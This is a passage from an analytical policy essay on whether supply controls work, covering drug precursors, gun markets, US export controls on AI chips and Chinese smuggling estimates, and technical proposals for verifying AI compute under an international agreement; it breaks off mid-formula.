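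Controls can also change who the producers are. The Czech Republic had many small methamphetamine producers when it restricted the drug's ingredients. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found no clear benefit to public health but growing involvement by organised crime and foreign nationals. This resembles Beccaria's fear that a rule helps the worst offenders, although the small producers who lost out here were also breaking the law.

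A more recent shock may have lasted longer. American deaths from fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, rose for years but began falling in mid-2023, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate was down by more than a third. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (2026), Kasey Vangelov and colleagues combined American and Canadian government data with discussions on Reddit and concluded that fentanyl had become scarcer. They think the most likely reason is that China restricted the chemicals used to make it. Deaths also fell in Canada, where drug policies are very different, which makes it harder to attribute the American decline to policing or treatment in the United States alone.

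The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the study excellent but treats a supply shock as only one possible cause, along with safer drug use and wider access to naloxone, a medicine that reverses overdoses. *Study*, a University of Maryland article on the research (Driscoll, 2026), reports that the decline has lasted longer than experts expected, although producers can still turn to other chemicals and methods. If shortage is the main cause, it may have saved tens of thousands of lives, even if fentanyl production eventually recovers.

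### The underground gun market in Chicago

Chicago offers a test of the claim that banning guns leaves criminals well armed. The city banned new handgun registrations in 1982 and had no licensed gun shops. *Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, Ludwig, Venkatesh and Braga, 2007) examines how people on the South Side got guns anyway. Venkatesh interviewed gang members, gun sellers, thieves, prostitutes, police officers and teenagers, and his colleagues compared the results with surveys of arrestees in 22 cities.

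Many of these people found guns surprisingly hard to buy. They often paid a few hundred dollars for a poor-quality pistol, well above its legal price. Most did not know a seller, so they relied on brokers, who typically charged $30 to $50. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the brokers' deals fell through because the broker could not find a gun or someone became frightened. Buyers also struggled to find ammunition and had little chance to check whether a gun worked.

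Cook and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the market. They estimate that the neighbourhoods they studied had about 1,400 gun sales a year, compared with at least 200,000 cocaine sales. A cocaine user buys often and learns whom to trust, while a gun buyer can keep the gun for years. Sellers who rarely meet the same customer twice have more reason to suspect that a buyer is an undercover officer. This difference may also help explain why the methamphetamine market recovered so quickly.

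Gangs had better access to guns but did not sell them freely. Their leaders preferred to lend or rent them to members, since shootings attract the police and scare away drug customers. So the law made guns expensive and the supply unreliable, but people could still get them, and getting them stayed difficult for as long as the market was small and risky. However, the interviews come from one part of one city, and they cannot separate the effect of the handgun ban from that of ordinary policing.

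Surveys of prisoners are less encouraging. Wright and Rossi (1986), in *Armed and Considered Dangerous*, questioned more than 1,800 men in state prisons, most of whom expected little trouble getting a handgun after their release. Alper and Glaze (2019), in *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes*, report that 43 per cent of prisoners surveyed in 2016 who had carried a gun during their offence got it on the street or in the underground market. Only about 10 per cent got it from a shop or other retailer, so checks on retail buyers would have missed most of them.

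But a survey of armed offenders leaves out those who wanted a gun and failed to get one. In the 2016 survey, about four-fifths of prisoners had not carried a gun during their offence. Many probably did not want one, and the survey does not show how many of the others had tried to get one.

In GAO's *Internet Firearm Sales* (2017), agents tried 72 times to buy guns from private sellers on ordinary websites and failed every time, FedScoop reported. Sellers refused in 56 cases, 27 of them because the agent had admitted to being barred from owning a gun. A real offender would be unlikely to admit this, so the result mostly shows that ordinary sellers obey the law when they know it applies. On hidden websites, the agents did not say whether they were barred, and two of their seven attempts succeeded. GAO warns that its results do not represent the market as a whole.

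### Do gun laws reach offenders?

Most studies of gun laws compare places that changed their rules with places that did not, and they disagree about whether the laws reduce violence. The Brady Act, which took effect in 1994, required background checks on buyers at licensed dealers. Ludwig and Cook (2000), in *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act*, compared the 32 states that had to introduce stricter procedures with the others, which already had them. They found no difference in adult homicide trends between the two groups. This may be because the law did not cover private sales, where many offenders get their guns. The law may also have reduced trafficking from the 32 states into the others, in which case homicide would have fallen in both groups and the comparison would miss some of the benefit.

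Connecticut went further in 1995 by requiring handgun buyers to get a permit, even for private sales. Rudolph and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Connecticut's Permit-to-Purchase Handgun Law and Homicides*, estimated that the law reduced gun homicides by 40 per cent over ten years. They compared Connecticut with a weighted average of other states that had a similar trend before the law. A later analysis over a longer period estimated a 28 per cent reduction. California also extended background checks to private sales in the early 1990s, but Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues (2019) found no fall in gun deaths there over the following decade. The permit may explain Connecticut's better result, since buyers had to apply in person and give their fingerprints, but a single state is weak evidence for this.

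The best evidence that a gun law can restrain people who would never obey it comes from Mexico. In 2004 the United States let its ban on certain semi-automatic rifles and other "assault weapons" expire. California kept its own ban, so these weapons became newly available across the border from some parts of Mexico but not others. Dube, Dube and García-Ponce (2013), in *Cross-Border Spillover*, compared Mexican municipalities near Texas, Arizona and New Mexico with those near California.

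After 2004, homicides, gun homicides and gun seizures all rose more in places near the three states without a ban. Dube and colleagues estimate that the change caused about 240 additional deaths a year near the border. Their data end in 2006, before the Mexican government began its military campaign against the cartels, so that campaign cannot explain the difference.

The American ban seems to have limited these buyers' access to guns while it was in force, even though other guns were available and the buyers included drug traffickers with plenty of money and smuggling experience. Otherwise, its end should have made little difference to them. But the increase in killings was concentrated where Mexican local elections had become more competitive. Dube and colleagues suggest that political competition had broken up informal agreements between officials and traffickers, so easier access to guns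 did the most damage where people already had a reason to fight.

The same ban probably had less effect inside the United States, where ordinary pistols were adequate for most criminals. In an evaluation for the Justice Department, Koper (2004) found that assault weapons accounted for only about 2 to 8 per cent of gun crimes before the ban.

### Buyers who can wait

A teenager in Chicago may want a gun because of a quarrel that week. If the broker takes too long, the quarrel may end, or he may fight without a gun. A government planning a weapons programme over ten years can try again when a deal fails. If each attempt has a 35 per cent chance of failing, independent of the others, a buyer who can make five attempts has only about a half of 1 per cent chance of failing every time.

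Money also helps states get around controls. A mark-up of $200 may stop a teenager from buying a pistol, but Russia has paid several times the normal price for machine tools. States can also set up trading companies abroad, use diplomats as couriers, and train engineers to make what they cannot buy, and their own police will not arrest the people who do this. Controls may therefore work less well against governments than evidence from impatient buyers with little money suggests.

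In other ways a government is easier to stop than an individual criminal. It may have to buy far more than the single pistol a robber needs. Libya's order for centrifuges came to roughly a million parts. Each extra purchase is another chance for a seller to become suspicious, as the foreign seller did in GAO's test. A state also has trade, allies and territory that others can threaten, and it cannot hide by changing its name and moving, as a person can.

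A temporary shortage also does more good with drugs than with nuclear weapons. If methamphetamine is scarce for 18 months, the hospital admissions avoided in that time are still a gain even if the market then recovers completely. But a country that gets a nuclear weapon 18 months late can still threaten others with it for decades. As with the bombing of reactors, the delay helps mainly if something else ends the programme in the meantime.

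## What the record of AI chip controls shows

Chinese AI companies have as much money and patience as a government buying centrifuges, but the chips they want pass through a supply chokepoint. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's best AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them.

### Four years of changing rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that the bureau wanted to keep China from using advanced computing for surveillance, intelligence and military modernisation, including nuclear weapons.

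| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States requires a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | It tightens the limits and extends them to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries |
| 2024 | Nvidia introduces the H20, a weaker chip that meets the new limits |
| April 2025 | The United States requires a licence for the H20 as well |
| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restriction, but China then restricts imports of the chip |
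| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to China |
| November 2026 | A new rule requires licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips before April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Together, those chips had the same computing speed as about 220,000 Nvidia H100s.

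The Wire China points out that the H200 decision came on the same day American prosecutors announced they had broken up an operation smuggling H200s and other chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that US records show approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China. These would equal about 879,000 H100s if they were all H200s, which calculate at the same speed as H100s, but only about 130,000 if they were all H20s. China may also refuse the chips, so fewer may be delivered than were approved.

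All of these are American rules that China never agreed to, so the Chinese government is an outsider to the regime. A company in Shenzhen that buys a smuggled chip may be breaking American law, but Epoch AI notes that reselling such chips is legal inside China. The Chinese embassy told Gerut that the United States was "abusing export control measures". No inspector looks for the chips once they arrive, and American prosecutors can reach only the suppliers, middlemen and buyers who travel or own property outside China. The record of the chip controls is therefore evidence about whether suppliers can withhold a technology, and it reveals little about whether China would keep a promise it had made.

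### Estimating what smugglers brought in

Customs records show much of Russia's trade in Western electronics, but no comparable records exist for smuggled AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the AI compute in China, and similar to what xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time.

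Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways. The first starts with chips leaving legal supply chains. Court documents and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe missing or diverted chips worth almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Most smuggling probably goes unnoticed, so Epoch AI divides by the share that it thinks investigators and journalists have found. Its median guess for this share is 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. (A footnote in the same report gives the upper end as 60 per cent.)

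Dividing 300,000 by 25 per cent gives 1.2 million, almost double Epoch AI's final figure, mainly because Epoch AI first discounts the allegations. Two cases supply nearly nine-tenths of the 300,000. In the larger one, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the alleged $2.5 billion worth of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro reached China. In the other, concerning the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, it assumes that between zero and 50,000 chips did. Taking the middle of both ranges and adding the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80 per cent accurate, which lowers the figure to about 150,000.

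| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled, if the detected part is 150,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI runs many simulations instead of using midpoints like these. Each simulation uses a random value for every uncertain quantity, and the results have a median of about 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate alone can produce almost all of that range.

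Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI bases its guess partly on the rates it cites for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It expects investigators to find a larger share of smuggled chips than of some other illicit goods, because catching one regular smuggler can expose years of earlier deals. That seems reasonable for large schemes that leave invoices and emails. It is less convincing for people who carry a few chips in a suitcase, though they probably account for a small share of smuggled chips.

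The second method uses China's black market. Resale is legal there, so dealers advertise, and reporters have counted them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, which it estimates at between about 200 and 12,000. If 75 dealers sell 1,600 chips each, the total is 120,000 a year. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers, which brings the total to about 146,000. Its simulations for both years give a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

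Epoch AI then averages the two sets of simulations, giving more weight to the first method. The two methods agree fairly well, but this is only mildly reassuring because each range spans roughly a factor of ten. Averaging also narrows the range because it treats the two methods' errors as independent. Both methods rely on journalists and include some of the same cases, so the true uncertainty may be wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

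### Other estimates, and better chips

Two earlier estimates are lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated smuggling in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI gives the three sets of figures in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent intervals:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
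|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ mostly in which chips they assume smugglers carried. Epoch AI assumes a larger share of newer models, so it estimates more computing power from a similar number of chips. Each median lies well inside the other two ranges, partly because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method.

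Epoch AI's figures also suggest that smuggled chips became more powerful. The number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, from 169,000 to 280,000, while their total computing power tripled. The average chip's power therefore rose from 0.94 to 1.7 H100-equivalents. Buyers willing to pay could apparently get new technology quickly. In mid-2025 the Financial Times found that the B200, then one of Nvidia's newest chips, was the most widely available model on the Chinese black market.

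Black-market buyers usually paid one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price for chips, according to Epoch AI. In one case it lists, chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million, which cut what a fixed budget could buy by about half. In another, chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a cut of about a fifth.

### What prosecutors have proved

By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026). Much of what they are accused of remains unproved.

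| Case | Admitted in court | Still alleged or under investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025 | Prosecutors charged two other men later that year |
| Supermicro servers | Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 | The company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty; two other defendants are fugitives |
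| Megaspeed | Nothing | The company is under criminal investigation but has not been charged |

In the Operation Gatekeeper case, Hsu and others falsified shipping papers and exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100-equivalents as having reached China, based on the plea agreement. At the prices in two other smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists, $160 million would buy roughly 4,300 to 6,400 H100s, so a large share of the chips may never have reached China. The authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

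The Supermicro case is much larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, along with the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and a sales manager, Ruei-Tsang Chang, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Epoch AI notes that the indictment specifies only $510 million worth as having reached China, although it also alleges that most of the servers went there. Sun admitted four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The indictment alleges that he helped mislead a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect servers that had already gone to China. Supermicro is not a defendant. Liaw's trial has moved to March 2027, according to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*.

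On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese electronics executive, Shuwei Shao, to the case. They allege that Shao paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and helped arrange their shipment to China. Scribner (2026) reports in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that some chips allegedly went to a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. Chang and Shao are the two fugitives.

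The new charges may also mean that Epoch AI's estimate counts some servers twice, in both the Supermicro and Megaspeed totals. In April, Epoch AI treated the two cases as separate because reports suggested that Megaspeed bought from other suppliers. Prosecutors now allege that a front company bought more than 1,000 Supermicro servers for Megaspeed (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*).

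Megaspeed is under suspicion largely because many of the chips it imported are unaccounted for. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 could be in China, in storage or with another customer. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police in June 2025. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Singapore has its own inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases. The US Commerce and Justice Departments say that Justice then took the lead in the American investigation. According to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), the New York Times reported instead that the Commerce inquiry had stalled after Nvidia's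 lawyer intervened.

### Whom the punishments can deter

The simple inspection game gives a rough idea of how heavy these punishments need to be. If a smuggler has a 25 per cent chance of being caught, the punishment must be at least three times the prize, because 0.75/0.25 is 3. Epoch AI's 25 per cent is a share of all smuggled chips, so the chance for any one smuggler could be quite different.

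The penalties may well be enough to deter a large American company. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China. The fine was twice the value of the sales, and so more than twice the profit. A broker who can stay in China risks much less, since American courts cannot imprison a fugitive. As with the arms embargoes, the rule mainly restrains the sellers with the most to lose.

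Careful sellers still make smuggling harder. Prosecutors allege that three people tried in 2023 to buy 750 servers for $170 million under false pretences, and that one company's compliance checks stopped the deal. A second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed. Epoch AI leaves known failures like these out of its database because it is estimating how many chips arrive, so the database cannot be used to calculate the share of attempts that the controls stop.

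Enforcement has been slow and understaffed. Most investigations take years, according to a lawyer Gerut interviewed. The administration has asked Congress for enough money to double the export control workforce. If Congress agrees, the detection rate could rise well above its level in 2024 and 2025.

### Nvidia's defence

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used to say there was no evidence that its chips were being diverted to China (Bloomberg, *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials*, 2026). On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." But he said that Nvidia had complied with the controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). The company's defence is that it did not know (Gioino, *‘Troubling and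 potentially telling’*, 2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its records.

Nvidia also argues that diversion is "a recipe for failure", because the company refuses to service or support smuggled systems. The lack of support may handicap a buyer running thousands of chips together, where faults are common. However, buyers pay high prices on the black market, which suggests that many can manage without Nvidia's help.

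The controls depend on Nvidia to check its customers, although it profits from selling to them. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that senators asked Huang about an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

### Renting chips abroad

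Instead of smuggling American chips, a Chinese company can rent time on them in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and use them over the internet. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its estimate and says American rules generally allowed them, with restrictions on certain users and uses. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much compute Chinese companies rent. BIS gave no estimate when it issued its rule against the practice, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

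The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the speed of the chips multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers they process. One H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That is a tiny amount for a leading AI company, and roughly a thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China.

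Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule conditionally exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for users. Because BIS thinks dealers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand may pass chips on, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to those countries, but it excludes many American-owned buyers. China called the controls "economic coercion".

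It is unclear whether the earlier rentals broke any rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in guidance from May 2026 that chips for Chinese-headquartered companies needed a licence wherever they were, but it did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop existing work. Morrison Foerster, a law firm whose clients include companies affected by the controls, thinks some of the November rule's statements about past rentals are contestable. Many Chinese companies may have thought they were obeying American law.

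Stopping Chinese companies from renting chips would weaken American leverage over them. A rented chip stays in a building that American officials can ask to visit, and its owner can cut the customer off. Chinese companies that rent are a little like countries that buy foreign reactor fuel, because they have a supply to lose. If they can no longer rent, some may do without, but others will have more reason to buy smuggled or Chinese-made chips, which the United States cannot switch off.

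### How much compute China has

Epoch AI's figures imply that at the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, and that smuggling added 660,000, or 55 per cent more. The total of about 1.9 million was between 8 and 9 per cent of the world's AI compute. Smuggled chips made up about a fifth of China's total at the low end of Epoch AI's range and more than half at the high end.

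Subtracting the 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s from the 1.2 million leaves about a million. This is an upper limit on what China had made for itself by then. The true amount was probably much lower, because China had also bought other Nvidia chips legally. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that BIS's controls worked, but his estimate is plausible because the United States and its allies also restrict the machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

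Nvidia's past sales allow a rough estimate of how much AI compute China would have had without the controls. In late 2023 the company told investors that China and the other newly restricted countries had been providing 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept a fifth of the world's AI compute, it would have had about 4.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than twice its actual stock. On that assumption, smuggling replaced about a fifth of the compute that the controls took away. In Russia, new trade routes made up for about half of the lost imports of sanctioned goods.

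The comparison probably exaggerates what China lost. American companies have increased their spending on AI so fast that China's share might have fallen even without the controls. But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

The controls seem much less able to keep chips from the Chinese military, which was their first stated purpose. A weapons laboratory may need only a few thousand chips to run simulations or analyse images. It could get them even if the controls stopped 99 per cent of smuggling, just as Russian arms makers got the parts they needed most. Chip controls are better suited to limiting how many very large AI systems a country can train and run.

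### Distillation and the open-weight gap

Chinese developers can also learn from American models without having the chips that trained them. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This still takes compute, but less than developing the same abilities independently.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing ones. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason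 Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. A developer that relied on distillation alone would probably stay a little behind the models it copied, because it could start copying each one only after that model existed.

China's best models are a little behind America's. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best public American models by about three months in December 2026. Kimi is the strongest open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind.

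The lag is longer by other measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) compares models on cybersecurity tasks, and American senators have cited estimates that China's frontier AI is six to nine months behind. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that American companies have not released, some of which are reportedly much stronger. Benchmarks measure how well one copy of a model performs, but a country with less compute can run fewer copies and serve fewer users, even if each copy is just as good.

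The open-weight gap also measures how long everyone outside the leading companies waits for similar capabilities. A small state or a criminal group can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and run it on a modest number of chips or a rented server. Controls on chip sales to China do very little to prevent this, except by slowing the Chinese companies that publish such models.

### Did the controls slow China or help its chipmakers?

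Supporters of the controls argue that China would be level with the United States, or ahead of it, if its companies could buy all the chips they wanted. A rough calculation shows how this could be true even though the gap is small. If the compute behind the leading models quadruples every year, roughly as it has over the past decade, halving a country's compute sets it back six months. If the controls cut China's stock from 4.4 million H100-equivalents to 1.9 million, they would have delayed it by about seven months.

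The best Chinese open-weight model trails by only about three months, so China might lead by four months without the controls. But this calculation holds only if progress depends solely on a country's total compute, and a company can put most of its chips into training one important model and run fewer copies of it. Distillation, rented chips and better algorithms may also have made up for much of the shortage. If so, chips are less of a chokepoint than the designers of the controls assumed.

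Critics say the controls created the black market and shielded Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition. Greg Thomas, whose firm tracks grey-market chips, told Gerut that scarcity had made smuggling almost irresistible: "The money is just too good." Epoch AI found that smuggling grew from 2024 to 2025 and thinks the H20 ban was part of the reason. When the United States lifted that ban, black-market demand seemed to fall at first.

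The controls fail if smuggled chips replace the legal ones, but on the rough figures above, smuggling replaced only a small part of the lost legal trade. More smuggling does not by itself mean that the controls failed, because a market with no restrictions has no smuggling and much more trade.

The argument that controls help Chinese chipmakers is harder to answer. A Chinese company that cannot rely on Nvidia has good reason to buy from Huawei, and the money helps Huawei improve its next chip. But China was paying for a domestic chip industry before the 2022 controls, and it restricted Nvidia's H20 after the United States had allowed sales again. This suggests that its government wants to replace American chips whether or not it can buy them. Controls may have sped up that decision, but four years is too short to tell by how much.

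The H200 approvals could provide better evidence. If scarcity was the main cause of smuggling, black-market prices should fall towards the legal price as licensed chips arrive. If the Chinese government keeps its companies from buying those chips, the sales lost to Huawei will look more like a result of Chinese policy, which American export rules can do little to change.

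## Technical studies of verifying AI computing

US chip controls are meant to keep computing power from a rival that never agreed to go without it. An international agreement on AI would more likely let each side keep its chips and allow others to check how it used them. No such agreement exists, so the evidence about these checks comes from engineers, who analyse possible methods on paper and sometimes build prototypes and try to defeat them.

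Inspectors need to know where AI chips are, what they are running, and whether any sites are undeclared. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early verification design. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and developers would keep records that let inspectors check how each snapshot was produced. Governments would monitor the supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of untracked chips.

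*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, either taps on the cables between chips or sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation. States could probably get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

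If each of the six layers independently had an even chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 98 per cent of the time. But a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, so the true figure could be much lower.

| Method | What it could help establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Timing a chip's reply to a signal | Roughly where the chip is | Prototypes; Alphabet reportedly uses something similar on its own chips |
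| Registry that follows chips from the factory | Who holds each chip | Proposed |
| Repeating parts of a declared training run | Whether the declaration is true | Proposed |
| Fingerprinting data that enters or leaves a data centre | Whether undeclared results are getting out | Designed but not built |
| Readings from a chip's built-in sensors | Whether the chip is training a model | Tested on nine types of chip |
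| Probe on a chip's power cable | The same | Tested on single chips |
| Power meter for a whole data centre | Whether a large training run is under way | Simulated |
| Satellite images and public records | Whether large undeclared sites exist | Researchers already use them to find data centres |

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) also find that many of the ideal methods are not yet feasible, but argue that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them. That may be technically right, but closer inspection also worsens the trade-off between transparency and security.

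### Where the chips are

A registry is easiest to start at the factory. Chip production has other chokepoints besides TSMC. Only three companies make the fast memory that advanced AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this tracking to work even if an agreement has to cover small amounts of compute. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

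A registry is less useful for chips that have already been sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to their owners. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips, or 5 per cent of the total, unaccounted for. Many of these may be in ordinary data centres whose owners have no reason to hide them.

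A location check can show whether a registered chip has moved. In the design TechSpot describes, a server sends a message to the chip over a secure channel and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer unless someone has copied the secret key that identifies it. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The check can usually show which country a chip is in, but not who is renting it over the internet.

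The technology for checking AI chips' locations seems close to ready. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports these checks, says working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chips. *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* (Tom's Hardware) cites two sources who said Alphabet, Google's parent company, already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way.

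A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require some check of this kind on exported AI chips. Eight House members from both parties introduced it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). A House committee passed a revised version in March 2026. That version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could mean location signals, statements from companies or inspections. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft bill excludes consumer hardware and leaves more invasive mechanisms for later study.

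These options differ greatly in strength. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones, so a company might know when to expect a visit. Inspectors can also be deceived, as allegedly happened in the Supermicro case. Statements from companies would leave the government relying on the sellers and buyers it wants to check.

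The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips and cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. In December 2025 Nvidia announced software called Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling.

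A stronger objection is that foreign buyers might distrust tracked chips and turn to other suppliers, a fear described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. If enough buyers switched, the United States would lose the control over the chip supply that makes the checks possible.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the three bills needed only his approval to go into the package. The Chip Security Act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Beijing had denounced the plan in July (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global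 supply chains*, 2026).

### Checking a declared training run

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. If a developer keeps regular snapshots of the weights, along with the data and settings used between them, an inspector can repeat randomly chosen stretches of training on trusted computers and check whether each one produces the next snapshot.

The inspector need not repeat the whole run. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false record is

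1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

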